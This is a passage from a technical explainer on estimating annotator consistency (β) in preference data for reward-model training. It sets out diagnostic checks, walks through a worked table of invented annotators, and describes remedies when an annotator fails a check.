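The annotator in the example should have a β of 2 on the 85 percent of his work that isn't medical, where he picks the panel's preferred option 95 percent of the time. His fitted β of 0.6 gives those answers less than a third of the weight they should have. Suppose that two people on a panel of ten share his medical preferences. With equal weights, they would have 20 percent of the total weight on medical questions, but if their β is 0.6 and everyone else's is 2, they have 7 percent. In a joint fit, the reward then moves further from their preferences, and their β may fall again in the next round. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research showing that majority voting can under-represent social groups, and weighting by β can do the same less visibly.

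Down-weighting inconsistent annotators can also shift the results in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between the inconsistency ratio and the average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts, but they leave open whether this filtering would produce a better reward model. The consistent annotators may have been more careful or just stricter.

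### The checks, in order

These checks use answers held out from fitting the reward and β. Without held-out answers, almost any model can look good. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested how well one annotator's choice matched the others' in the HelpSteer3 dataset. When the test reused the annotations that had formed the combined label, agreement was 100 percent at every preference strength except a tie.

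1. **Repeats.** Apply the earlier test of fit to held-out repeated pairs. A difference of more than two standard errors between predicted and observed agreement is a failure. Agreement that is too high points to a preference the reward lacks, or to memory, and agreement that is too low points to an inflated β or a change in the person. If nearly everyone is above the prediction, the reward model is the likelier culprit than any one annotator.
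2. **Difficulty.** Sort pairs by the gap predicted from other people's answers, then fit β separately to close, middling and wide gaps. A β that falls steadily as the gaps widen is a failure. If it falls for the whole panel, the reward model may be exaggerating its widest gaps.
3. **Topic.** Fit β separately for each main type of question. The check fails if β is far lower on one topic or turns negative.
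4. **Time.** Fit β separately to the early and late parts of the work. A clear drop suggests fatigue, and a clear rise suggests learning. With 50 answers in each half, even at the best difficulty, a drop of less than about 45 percent is within two standard errors of no change.
5. **Gold questions.** Compare accuracy on gold questions with agreement on ordinary pairs that have similar predicted gaps. Much higher accuracy on gold is a failure. The person may have different values, the reward model may be wrong, or the annotator may recognise the gold questions.

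The next table applies these checks to three invented annotators. All figures are expected values with no sampling error. Each annotator answers equal numbers of pairs with gaps of 1, 2 and 4, and a fit without lapses gives all three the same β. Their consistency doesn't change over time, so the table leaves out the check for such changes.

| Invented figures | Noisy | Lapsing | Different values |
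|---|---|---|---|
| True behaviour | β = 0.6 | β = 2, answers 30% of questions at random | β = 2, opposite preference on medical questions |
| Fitted β, no lapses | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Agreement on repeats, predicted | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Agreement on repeats, observed | 68% | 70% | 92% |
| β at gaps of 1, 2 and 4 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 | 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 |
| β on medical and other questions | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 | −2 and 2 |
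| Agreement with the panel's reward on ordinary pairs | 78% | 82% | 82% |
| Accuracy on factual gold questions with the same gaps | 78% | 82% | 95% |
| Accuracy on very easy questions (gap of 10) | over 99% | 85% | over 99% |

The noisy annotator passes every check, so β = 0.6 is a fair description. The lapsing annotator passes the repeat and topic checks but fails the difficulty check, and errors on the very easy questions confirm that lapses are the cause. The annotator with different values has exactly the same pattern across difficulties as the lapsing one, because wanting the opposite on 15 percent of pairs lowers agreement as much as answering 30 percent at random. Only repeats, topics and gold questions distinguish the two.

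With twenty repeats, the annotator with different values falls about 2.4 standard errors above the prediction. The lapsing annotator has a 96 percent chance of making at least one mistake on twenty very easy questions, but telling lapses from noise by difficulty alone takes about 65 answers at each gap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5 to 8 percent of each person's items be repeats, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, and estimate that a 5 percent rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Fifteen to 20 repeats are enough to find large failures but too few to measure β precisely.

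An analyst who runs five checks on each of 50 annotators performs 250 tests, and about 12 will fail at two standard errors by chance. So it makes sense to run each check on the whole panel first, and to collect more answers from an annotator before acting on a single failure.

### What to do after a failure

If β falls as the gaps widen and the annotator misses very easy questions, the analyst should add a lapse rate to the model. For the lapsing annotator, the refit recovers β = 2 and λ = 30 percent. But it gives the same numbers for the annotator with different values, treating his medical preferences as misclicks, so the analyst should run the repeats before adding a lapse rate.

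If β is lower on one topic but still positive, the natural fix is to fit β by topic. Each person will have few answers per topic, so a prior should pull each topic's β towards the person's overall value. If β drops for the whole panel on one topic, the cause may be different, such as a reward model that is weak there or flaws that nobody notices. Fitting a lower β would then give the least weight to the answers that matter most for improving the learner. Expert gold questions on that topic, or a second round with more time and clearer instructions, can help find the cause. If β changes over time, the analyst can fit it separately for each period, shorten the sessions, or both.

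When an annotator answers repeated questions consistently, answers factual gold questions accurately and disagrees with the panel on an identifiable topic, the model needs a separate reward for that topic rather than a lower β. People who answer alike should share this reward so that there are enough answers to fit it. The analyst can find these people from their answers or from background information, though background was a weak guide in the PRISM analysis described earlier. If the system must end up with a single reward, someone should explicitly decide how much each group's preferences count, because otherwise the fitted β values will determine this.

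When the checks fail and there are too few answers to tell why, assuming a lower β is a reasonable stopgap for interpreting the answers, since underestimating β usually does less harm than overestimating it. The lower value should remain provisional, because the learner may otherwise stop asking that person and never collect the answers that would correct it.
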